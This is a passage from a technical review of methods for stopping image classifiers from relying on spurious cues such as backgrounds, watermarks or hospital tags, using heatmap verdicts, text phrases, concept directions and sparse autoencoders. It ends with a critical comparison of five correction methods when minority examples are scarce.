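| Skin lesions | 56.7% | 71.9% | 79.1% (120) | 74.0% (40) |

The 91.0% on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the verdicts help, because LaBonte and colleagues reached 88.0% just by refitting the last layer on half of that validation set. The CelebA result is more convincing, because SLIM reached 89.4% with 70 verdicts, while LaBonte and colleagues reached 73.7% by balancing only the classes.

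Xuan and colleagues also timed two kinds of annotation. Each kind had 60 online workers, and both used the same 120 images per dataset. Agreement is the average share of workers who gave an image its most common answer.

| Question | Waterbirds, time | Waterbirds, agreement | NICO, time | NICO, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which value of the cue is present? | 4.9 s | 81.9% | 7.9 s | 70.1% |
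| Does the heatmap highlight the right thing? | 4.5 s | 94.6% | 5.3 s | 95.1% |

NICO shows objects in many settings, so naming the setting takes longer than answering yes or no. On Waterbirds, verdicts save negligible time per image, and their advantage is in the agreement and the number of images. If portraits take about as long as birds, the 70 CelebA verdicts would take five minutes.

The result depends heavily on how many images SLIM selects in step 5. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% when it selected 10% of the Waterbirds training set, but 82.3% when it selected 12%. Choosing this setting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which aren't included in the count of 120 verdicts. SLIM also misses cues that a heatmap can't separate from the object, such as colour and lighting.

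### Describing the failure in a sentence

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets the annotator describe a cue in words. The interface shows validation images of one class, with correctly classified images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The annotator compares the two sides and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". For waterbirds, a good answer would be "forest".

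CLIP, an image-text encoder, then measures how similar each image is to the phrase, and a threshold divides the images into matches and non-matches. The user sees this division and a score from 0 to 1 for how well it separates errors from correct answers, and can try another phrase. The software applies the final phrase to the training images of that class and retrains the last layer to minimise

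$$\max\big(L(D_>),\,L(D_\le)\big)$$

where $D_>$ contains the images that match the phrase, $D_\le$ the rest, and $L$ is the average loss. The method resembles group DRO, but one sentence replaces the group labels.

CLIP's mistakes matter more when the minority group is smaller. If CLIP classifies "forest" correctly for 90% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, it would find 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it would also include 106 of the 1,057 on water. Only 32% of the matching images would belong to the minority group, though that is still much higher than its 5% share of all waterbirds.

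In the user study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. All the results below use the same frozen CLIP encoder.

| How the last layer was trained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Balanced classes | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
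| DFR | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 89.2% |

The average participant beat the better of the two methods that use only class labels by 18 points on CelebA but by just six on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell, from 96.0% with standard training to 84.1%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use each participant's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues picked by worst-group accuracy. A real user would have only the interface's score to go by. Many people wrote "forest" or "trees" for Waterbirds and "men" for CelebA, but others wrote "birds", "wings" or "been generated by ai". A phrase such as "birds" describes every image in the set, so it can't isolate the cue. Some participants noticed only very conspicuous differences, but several found that the CelebA classifier often missed people with dark blond or bleached hair, a problem the usual groups don't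 cover.

Lee and colleagues also used the interface themselves on ImageNet and described 31 failures, such as the model missing sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Few methods that need a label for each image could cover a dataset this large. But CLIP selected the test images with the same phrases it had used to divide the training images, so the result doesn't show whether CLIP matched those phrases to the right images.

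### A vision-language model as the annotator

In Clarify, CLIP only matches images to a phrase. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, go further and let a large vision-language model judge the heatmaps. A human expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class. The software then works through the following steps:

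1. It selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since a model that uses an easy cue tends to be confident.
2. It computes an attribution map for each one and divides the map into segments.
3. The vision-language model, called the Critic, receives the image, the segments, the correct class and the expert's description. It explains for each segment whether the region is relevant.
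4. A second call to a language model, the Judge, converts each explanation into a yes or no.
5. The rejected segments form a mask, and the classifier trains further with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The segments follow the classifier's attributions instead of the outlines of objects. If $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total positive attribution and $z_i$ its position, the software fits $J$ overlapping Gaussian blobs by maximising

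$$\sum_i p_i\,\log\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ give the position and shape of blob $j$, and $\pi_j$ is the share of the attribution it accounts for. Each pixel then joins its most probable blob. Koebler and colleagues also tried a general segmentation model, which often put the cue and the knee in the same segment.

In the knee X-ray dataset, 50% of the healthy knees had an "L" or "R" tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. Selecting images with confident predictions helped find the tags, which appeared in 56% of those images, compared with 25% of a random sample. The 256 images used had seven segments each, which made 1,792 regions to judge. A person would need more than two hours to do this at 4.5 seconds per region, whereas the expert here only described two classes.

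The gain depended on which vision-language model gave the verdicts:

| Critic and Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Verdict accuracy is the share of rejected segments that contained part of a tag. It doesn't count tags the model overlooked, so even a score of 100% doesn't rule out mistakes. For the two larger models, the gains also varied by six to nine points between training runs, so the difference between their gains is uncertain. It is clearer that even a poor Critic helped. More than half of the segments GPT-4o-mini rejected contained no tag, but the classifier still improved, perhaps because the penalty was fairly weak and the ordinary loss preserved the useful features.

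The Critic could identify a tag as irrelevant, but it could not determine which part of the knee shows arthritis. On photographs of skin lesions, the descriptions led it to reject everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had named. Worst-group accuracy rose there too, without a substantial loss of overall accuracy on either dataset. The method needs an expert who can describe the relevant features, which is difficult when the skill is mostly intuitive.

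In a study of 18 people with a data science background and knowledge of medical images, participants agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant segments in 88% of cases and found that the corrected classifier's heatmaps better matched their expectations in 86%. The agreement on segments supports the Critic's verdicts, but the improved heatmaps are weaker evidence about the classifier because the training penalised those heatmaps directly.

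### Estimating a concept direction

A coloured tint or a change in brightness has no region to reject. It may still have a direction in the encoder's feature space. To find the direction for water, a person marks whether each image in a small set shows any. Let $a$ be an image's feature vector at some layer and $q$ the mark, 1 for water and 0 for none. The estimate is

$$v=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

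which equals the average feature vector with water minus the average without it.

The older approach trains a linear classifier to detect the cue and takes its weights as the direction, but those weights can point the wrong way. Suppose the first feature equals $q+d$ and the second equals $d$, where $q$ depends on whether the picture contains water and $d$ depends on the lighting. Adding water changes only the first feature, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. A classifier can detect water perfectly by subtracting the second feature from the first, but this gives the direction $(1,-1)$, which is 45 degrees off. The difference between the average features of pictures with and without water gives $(1,0)$ if there are enough images. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes the errors of classifier-based directions to distracting signals like $d$.

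Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured the error by adding known artefacts to images: a timestamp, extra brightness, and a hidden message that altered pixel values almost invisibly. They compared the average change in the features with each estimated direction. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was above 0.9 for the covariance estimate and below 0.6 for four kinds of linear classifier or regression. Yet heatmaps of where the directions responded looked equally sensible for these three artefacts, so looking at examples is not a reliable way to check a direction.

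Delzer and Bender explain why the marked images should all come from one class. In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of images with water show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of images with land. If the cue lies along the first axis and the bird along the second, the difference between the water and land averages over the whole set is proportional to $(1,\,0.84)$, so removing it would also remove much of the bird. Among waterbirds alone, the difference is $(1,0)$. Using a single class requires at least one class that appears both with and without the cue.

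### Projecting the cue out or penalising it

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use such a direction to correct the model. P-ClArC, the projective version, adds a step to the network after the chosen layer:

$$h(a)=(I-vv^{\top})\,a+vv^{\top}z$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average feature vector of images without the cue. The step sets the component along $v$ to the same value for every image and leaves the rest unchanged. It may not need retraining.

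RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, instead trains the later layers with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to the cue:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\big(\nabla_a[m\cdot f(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(a)$ is the vector of class scores computed from the features, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $m$ is a vector that selects the classes to correct. With $m$, a user can stop the model from using water as evidence for "gull" while still allowing it as evidence for "lake". P-ClArC removes the cue for all classes. In both methods, the layers up to the chosen one must stay frozen, because further training could move the cue to another direction.

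If only a linear last layer with weights $w$ follows, the penalty in a two-class problem is $\lambda(w\cdot v)^2$. The gradient is then the same for every image, so reducing the model's dependence on the cue at the training images also reduces it on other images, which a penalty on input pixels doesn't guarantee. This protection weakens when several nonlinear layers follow.

A two-dimensional example shows what both methods do. Let the bird value $o$ be 1 for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the background value $s$ be 1 for water and $-1$ for land. The features are

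$$a=o\,u+s\,v+\text{noise}$$

with $v=(1,0)$ as the cue's direction, $u$ as the bird's, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature. The last layer has weights $(3,\,0.5)$, so it relies mostly on the background.

First suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with $u=(0,1)$. Without noise, a waterbird on land has the features $(-1,1)$ and a score of $-3+0.5=-2.5$, so the model predicts "landbird". Projecting out $v$, with $z=0$ for simplicity, leaves $(0,1)$ and a score of 0.5, so the model correctly predicts "waterbird". RR-ClArC starts with a penalty of $9\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large, it pushes the first weight towards zero, which leads to the same decisions.

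Now let the directions overlap, with $u=(0.8,\,0.6)$. A waterbird on land has the features $(-0.2,\,0.6)$ and a score of $-0.3$. Projection changes the features to $(0,\,0.6)$ and the score to 0.3, so the answer is right again. But it also removes 40% of the bird signal without reducing the noise.

| Accuracy | Perpendicular directions | Overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority groups, before | 98.9% | 100.0% |
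| Minority groups, before | 5.0% | 42.2% |
| Every group, after removing the cue | 97.7% | 88.5% |

The correction lowers accuracy on the majority groups by about one point when the directions are perpendicular and by more than 11 points when they overlap. The drop is larger with overlap because any linear rule that ignores $v$ completely must also lose the part of the bird signal that lies along $v$.

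Projection without retraining can also leave the model relying on a weight with the wrong sign. If the second weight had been $-0.5$, the model would still have classified the majority groups well in the overlapping case, because the first feature contains so much information about the bird. After projection, only the negative weight would be left, and accuracy would drop to 11.5%. Retraining the last layer would fix the sign.

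The choice of $z$ also matters. A skin lesion without a coloured patch is a natural reference point, but every bird photograph has some background. If land counts as "no cue", P-ClArC gives every image the land value. In the perpendicular case the score becomes $-3\pm0.5$, so the model classifies every bird as a landbird until someone refits the last layer.

### Separating directions that overlap

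Overlap is common in practice. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that attributes that often occur together in CelebA, such as beards and neckties, have similar directions, so removing one also alters the other. They estimate all the directions together and add a loss that pushes them apart:

$$L_{\text{orth}}=\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

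Each row of $C$ is a direction of length 1, so the entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the cosine similarities between directions. The loss is zero when the directions are all perpendicular to each other. Erogullari and colleagues made the directions almost perpendicular, and each one still detected its concept nearly as well as before.

Separating the estimated directions for beards and neckties makes them more accurate if they overlap only because the marked images usually contain both. If the encoder itself uses overlapping directions, the problem remains. In the example above, the cue's direction could be replaced with $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, which is perpendicular to the bird's. Removing this new direction would preserve the whole bird signal but also 80% of the background signal, and accuracy on the minority groups would be 65.5% instead of 88.5%.

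### One rule for a whole dataset

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a person gives a rule such as "never focus on rulers". The software estimates a direction for each of 17 concepts (12 clinical and five artefacts) from 70 images with the concept and 70 without. It then converts each image's features into 17 concept scores and trains a new final classifier on these scores, with a gradient penalty on the forbidden concept.

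To test this, Yan and colleagues built five datasets in which one artefact appeared in every training image of one class and in none of that class's test images. The table shows accuracy over both classes.

| Artefact and the class that has it | Before | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 75.9% |
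| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 62.2% |

The gain seems to depend on how much the model relied on the artefact. The original model recognised only 23.5% of melanomas when dark corners were missing and 55.8% when air pockets were missing, so there was less to correct for air pockets. The result for rulers is within the variation between runs. Yan and colleagues took their concept directions from linear classifiers, and less accurate directions may have limited some of the gains.

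### Muting neurons in a sparse autoencoder

A single direction may be too crude for a cue that appears in many forms, such as oceans, lakes and ponds. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), break the features into many smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as the activity of a larger set of neurons, most of them silent for any one image, and then reconstructs the original vector. It learns by minimising

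$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j\lvert h_{ij}\rvert$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, $\hat x_i$ its reconstruction, $h_{ij}$ the activity of neuron $j$, and $M$ the number of images. This step needs no labels. A person then marks whether the cue is present in a small set of images, and the software computes each neuron's correlation with those marks. It sets the 1% with the highest correlation to zero, reconstructs the features and passes them to the original last layer, which stays unchanged.

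The table gives worst-group accuracy for different numbers of labelled images. "One class" means that all the labelled images belong to a single class and half of them have the cue.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Muting, one class (50 images) | Muting, all groups (100 images) | DFR (100 images) | Muting, all groups (800 images) | DFR (800 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
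| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

With 50 labels, a ResNet-50 on skin lesions improved by about 41 points, and another 750 labels added almost nothing. The labels are only used to rank the neurons, and a few dozen can be enough for that. DFR needs more labels because it has to fit a new last layer. Labelling only one class is especially convenient for skin lesions because malignant lesions with a bandage are very rare.

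Muting did worse on the older AlexNet, where DFR beat it on Waterbirds with every number of labels. One likely reason is that AlexNet's autoencoder neurons still mixed birds with backgrounds, in which case muting can't separate them. The DFR baseline for the ResNet-50 is weak, at 83.4% compared with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with a similar number of labels. With only 100 test images per group, differences of a few points are weak evidence. Ahsan and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same until they had muted more than 70% of the neurons, so a user doesn't need group labels to find the right percentage.

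### What one wrong judgement affects

The table compares the human effort behind some of these results. Times marked "about" assume 4.5 seconds per answer, the time Xuan and colleagues measured for heatmap verdicts on bird images. The gains come from different datasets and baselines, so the table does not rank the methods.

| Method and task | Human effort | Gain in worst-group accuracy | Images affected by one judgement |
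|---|---|---|---|
| CRAYON, smiles | 3,000 answers, about 3.8 hours | 48 points | 1 |
| SLIM, CelebA validation images | 70 verdicts, about 5 minutes | 42 points | About 280 |
| Clarify, CelebA | One session of 2.7 minutes | 18 points over balanced classes | All 24,267 blond training portraits, if the phrase concerns that class |
| Vision-language Critic, knees | Two class descriptions | 16 points | Up to 256 |
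| Muting, skin lesions | 50 labels, about 4 minutes | 41 points | Every image, through the choice of neurons |

These methods save effort by applying each judgement to many images, so a mistake also affects many images. A wrong group label in a DFR set of 500 images affects only one image, but a vague phrase in Clarify splits an entire class incorrectly, and a poorly estimated concept direction removes the wrong information from every image the model processes.

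SLIM spreads each verdict to similar images, so a wrong verdict can affect much of a single group, even if the overall share of wrong labels doesn't rise. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, about 5% of the images will get a wrong one. In the Waterbirds training set, each of the 120 verdicts covers 40 images on average, and only 56 images show waterbirds on land. If most of those 56 lie in one or two clusters, one mistaken "no" could discard a large part of the group that the correction is meant to help.

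With so few verdicts, it takes little time to guard against mistakes by asking three people for each one and taking the majority answer. If each person is wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the 70 CelebA verdicts would still take about 16 minutes. Voting does not correct a misunderstanding that people share, such as the belief that any visible part of a face makes a heatmap relevant. Asking the same vision-language model three times also helps little, because it is likely to repeat its mistake. A person who checks a sample of the model's verdicts is more likely to notice the mistake.

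## Five correction methods compared when minority examples are scarce

Most of the results so far come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of images in each minority group, but a hospital or laboratory may have fewer than ten. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under that condition, starting each from the same biased classifier. DFR and group DRO use group labels directly. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the labels to estimate a concept direction for the cue, which P-ClArC projects out and RR-ClArC penalises. CFKD needs no group labels and adds generated counterexamples that a judge has checked.

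### The tasks

Squares is an artificial task in which each 64-by-64-pixel image shows a small red square at a random position, with some noise added. The classifier decides whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the cue. Because only these two brightness values matter, plotting a classifier's answers on a plane shows which of the two it uses.

Two tasks use CelebA portraits. In one, the classifier detects smiles and the cue is the opacity of a watermark. In the other, it detects blond hair and the cue is gender.

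In Camelyon17, the classifier decides whether microscope images of tissue contain breast cancer metastases. The spurious cue is the hospital, which can be recognized by color because images from one of the two hospitals are pinker and those from the other are more purple. Hospital and diagnosis could easily be linked in practice if one hospital mostly screened healthy people and the other mostly treated cancer.

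Follicles is the rat-ovary task from the CFKD papers. The cue is follicle size, which correlates naturally with the class. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles, 155 large primordial, 117 small growing and 459 large growing. Classifying by size alone would be correct for 82% of them.

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four tasks, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98% of the images in each class, so the four groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two cue values and only the other has the 98% pattern, so the groups have 250, 250, 490 and 10 images. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which left each minority group with eight training images and two validation images. The test sets are much larger, with 400 images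 per group for Squares and 1,700 for Camelyon17, although the blond task has only 165 test images in its minority group.

Each of the nine cases used its own ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, trained from random weights. The symmetric Squares model classified 97.5% of its validation images correctly but only 51.1% of the balanced test images.

### Scores before and after correction

Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. DFR, group DRO and the two ClArC methods received the true group labels.

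| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
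| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
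| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD has the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two more. Its lead is smaller in worst-group accuracy, where CFKD comes first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three, and the two methods' means differ by three points.

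The exception is asymmetric Camelyon17, the version of the tumour task on which CFKD failed even though its generated images looked plausible. RR-ClArC didn't improve average group accuracy there either, while the other three methods each gained about six points.

Group DRO and P-ClArC raised average group accuracy in every case. On symmetric Squares, group DRO got about half of the minority images right, and its average of 61.3% implies that accuracy on the majority groups fell to roughly 70%. The boundary in the plot of its answers is ragged. In contrast, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the minority groups without lowering it on the majority groups. The boundary after CFKD lies close to the ideal line, which depends only on the square.

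Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally beat the other two. The use of explanations may not be the reason, because P-ClArC and RR-ClArC compute their direction here from the same group labels that DFR uses. However, they rely less on the eight minority images. They can compute a direction from the difference between two averages and then train the later layers on all 800 images, whereas DFR discards all but 32.

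### Why DFR barely changed the classifier

On symmetric Squares, DFR raised average group accuracy by one point. The main reason Delzer and Bender give is that its 32 images, eight from each group, came from the training set, and the classifier already got them right. For one image with features $z$, a training step changes the weights of the correct class by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(1-p)\,z$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class and $\eta$ is the step size. If the network has memorised a gull in a forest and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.999, the step is 500 times smaller than it would be at 0.5. There is almost no error left to learn from, even though the model would misclassify the next gull in a forest.

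This problem comes partly from how Delzer and Bender ran the method. Kirichenko and colleagues replace the last layer with a new one and train it from scratch. Delzer and Bender instead adjusted the existing layer, without the L1 penalty. A new layer would have started with training error to reduce, but it would still have been fitting 512 features to 32 memorised images. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features of minority images in Waterbirds, the features of images used to train the encoder differed visibly from those of test images, while the features of held-out images did not.

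The results on Follicles support the explanation. The smallest group had 93 training images, so DFR used 372, and the uncorrected model classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. But this case has both more error to learn from and nearly twelve times as many images per group, so we can't tell which mattered.

Symmetric Smiling better separates the effect of memorisation from that of having too few images. The model had an average group accuracy of only 55.0% on its training images and classified only one of the eight images in its worst group correctly. This contradicts Delzer and Bender's statement that Follicles was the only dataset whose fine-tuning images the model had not already classified almost perfectly. Even with so many errors to learn from, DFR gained only six points. In the seven cases where the model had fitted every training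 image, the mean gain was three points. Memorisation probably held DFR back, but eight images per group seem to be too few even without it.

Their other explanation is that intervening at the last layer is too late when the cue is simple. A network may represent background brightness most clearly in its early layers and mix it with other information later. P-ClArC's results on Squares fit this idea, since the method worked best there when applied right after the first convolutional layer.

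According to Delzer and Bender, CFKD also adjusted only the last layer, and it reached 94.5% on the same Squares model. If so, this is strong evidence that the final features contained nearly everything needed to judge the square, and that DFR failed for lack of suitable images. The P-ClArC result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the layers after the projection train further, so a projection near the input lets almost the whole network adapt.

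The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues reports the same 94.5% but describes CFKD as retraining the classifier and does not mention a frozen encoder. If that run changed all the layers, its score would leave the question open. Refitting the last layer of the Squares model on a few hundred new, balanced images would settle it.

CFKD makes four counterfactuals for each of the 800 training images, or 3,200 in total. Even if the judge found that only a quarter of them had kept their original class, the two minority groups together would grow from 16 images to about 800.

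### Choosing settings with two validation images

With two validation images in a minority group, that group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric tasks, one such image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as 49 images from a majority group. This can make the validation average misleading. The uncorrected Camelyon17 model got 198 of its 200 validation images right, missing only the two images from one minority group. Its average group accuracy was therefore 75.0% on the validation set, compared with 55.3% on the test set.

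Comparing many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose a poorly corrected model is right half the time on both minority groups. It will classify all four minority validation images correctly with probability $0.5^4$, or 6%. A well corrected model that is right 90% of the time will do so with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%. In a search over 50 poor models and one good one, about three of the poor ones will classify all four images correctly. If the models do equally well on the majority groups and ties are broken at random, the search will pick the good model only about one time in five.

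Real searches are at least that large. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender varied the layer (13 options), the class used to estimate the direction (two), the type of estimate (two) and the way of summarising the features (three), giving 156 combinations. RR-ClArC adds the form and strength of its penalty, with strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. Models trained with different settings are not independent, so the calculation above overstates the number of lucky scores, but some risk remains. On the asymmetric blond task, validation accuracy was highest when projecting after the first layer, while test accuracy was highest when projecting after the sixth.

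A repeat of the experiment gives a rough measure of the noise. Delzer and Bender reran the methods with group labels obtained by clustering heatmaps. For Squares, these labels differed from the true ones for fewer than ten of the 1,000 images, so the scores should hardly have changed.

| Squares | True labels | Nearly identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| RR-ClArC, symmetric | 79.6 / 53.6 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
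| P-ClArC, asymmetric | 85.2 / 63.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 |
| Group DRO, symmetric | 61.3 / 50.3 | 64.2 / 49.0 |
| Group DRO, asymmetric | 77.1 / 58.8 | 76.8 / 56.0 |

The ClArC averages moved by seven and nine points, and their worst-group scores by more than 20, so a gap of less than ten points between a ClArC method and another method on a single task is weak evidence that either is better. Group DRO was much steadier, probably because it has few settings to search. CFKD came first six times, but it led the runner-up by more than ten points only on symmetric Squares and symmetric Smiling. How often it came first is better evidence for it than its lead on any single task.

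The problem remained on Follicles, which has larger validation groups. The chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% there, but the same settings would have given 81.1% with the covariance estimate of the direction instead of a linear classifier's weights.

CFKD avoids the two-image problem because it uses feedback accuracy to decide when to stop. With four counterfactuals for each of the 200 validation images, feedback accuracy is based on 800 verdicts. It is a less direct measure than accuracy by group, but one lucky image has little effect on it.

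### How far the ranking carries over

The networks in this study learned everything from 800 images. Most users would start from a pretrained encoder, which greatly improved DFR's results on Waterbirds. On Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues compared CFKD and DFR both with a network trained from scratch and with the pretrained tissue model UNI:

| Network | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
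| ResNet-18 from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, with further training | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, frozen, with a linear classifier | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

CFKD's lead over DFR shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.6 with the frozen encoder. The ranking may therefore apply more to small networks trained from scratch than to the models people usually correct.

DFR's score for the ResNet-18 in this table is also nearly nine points higher than the 63.2% in the later study, although the task is the same. The two papers disagree about DFR on four of the five tasks they share, while CFKD's scores are identical throughout:

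| Task (symmetric versions, and Follicles) | DFR, 2025 paper | DFR, 2026 study | CFKD, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 52.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 53.0% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 77.5% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 71.9% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 73.3% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

On Follicles, CFKD beats DFR by 10.6 points in one paper and by 1.2 in the other. The smaller gap is well within sampling error, because the test set has only about 150 images. The identical CFKD scores suggest that the later study reused the earlier runs, so it is not an independent replication, despite the word "reproducibility" in its title. Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Bender is the first author of the papers that introduced CFKD and its image generator. Developers usually know how to get the best out of their own method, and the DFR baseline here lacks several parts of the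 original procedure. A test by a group with no stake in any of the five methods would be stronger evidence.

Delzer and Bender acknowledge that the lack of held-out images probably weakened DFR. Setting images aside would have left less data for training the classifier that all five methods had to repair, and giving DFR extra images would have been unfair to the other methods. Their rule against held-out images suits someone who inherits a finished model with its training data and can't collect more. Someone who can train the model again could instead save the minority images for retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with good results on CelebA.

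Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it had little error to learn from. It normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that already fitted nearly all its training images. It often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand.

CFKD used an oracle network in place of a person. The other four methods received true group labels, which is also a generous assumption, but those labels describe only the 1,000 available images, while the oracle had learned from many more examples of the rare groups. A human expert has such knowledge too, so the design is reasonable, but the scores are realistic only if the expert can judge thousands of generated images as consistently as a network does.

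### What people would have to do

The table shows the estimated human work for 1,000 images that already have class labels. The estimates are based on five seconds per answer, about how long workers took to name the background in a Waterbirds image.

| Method | What a person does | Answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, group DRO | Records the value of the cue in every training and validation image | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
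| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Records the cue in the training images of one class and in all validation images | 600 | 50 minutes |
| CFKD | Compares each image with four altered versions and says whether the class has changed | 4,000 | 5.6 hours |

DFR fits its layer to only 32 images, but someone has to look through all 800 training images to find the 16 rare ones. For the ClArC methods, Delzer and Bender tried both classes as the source of the direction, which raises the number of answers to 1,000. The CFKD figure covers one set of validation counterfactuals. Comparing several versions of the corrected model by feedback accuracy would take another 800 verdicts per version if the software made new counterfactuals each time.

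The annotation hours also require different levels of expertise. Anyone can see whether a tissue image is pink or purple, but deciding whether an altered image still shows a tumour takes a pathologist. On Follicles, a toxicologist would have to judge more than 5,000 counterfactuals if there were four for each training and validation image. Fewer might be enough, since the first CFKD experiment on follicles used 300, though without a measured gain in accuracy.

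Once someone has identified the cue, labelling it may take no human work. For example, Camelyon17 records each image's hospital, and software can measure background brightness or follicle size. The extra work CFKD requires is therefore easiest to justify when nobody knows the cue, or when the rare groups are empty and the other four methods can't be used without modification.

Annotation mistakes matter more for the methods that rely on group labels. If an annotator gets the cue wrong in 1% of the images, about four of the 392 images in a majority group will be added to a minority group with only eight real members, making a third of that group mislabeled. Quickly rechecking the dozen images marked as rare would catch most of these errors. A 1% error rate among thousands of CFKD verdicts would do little harm.

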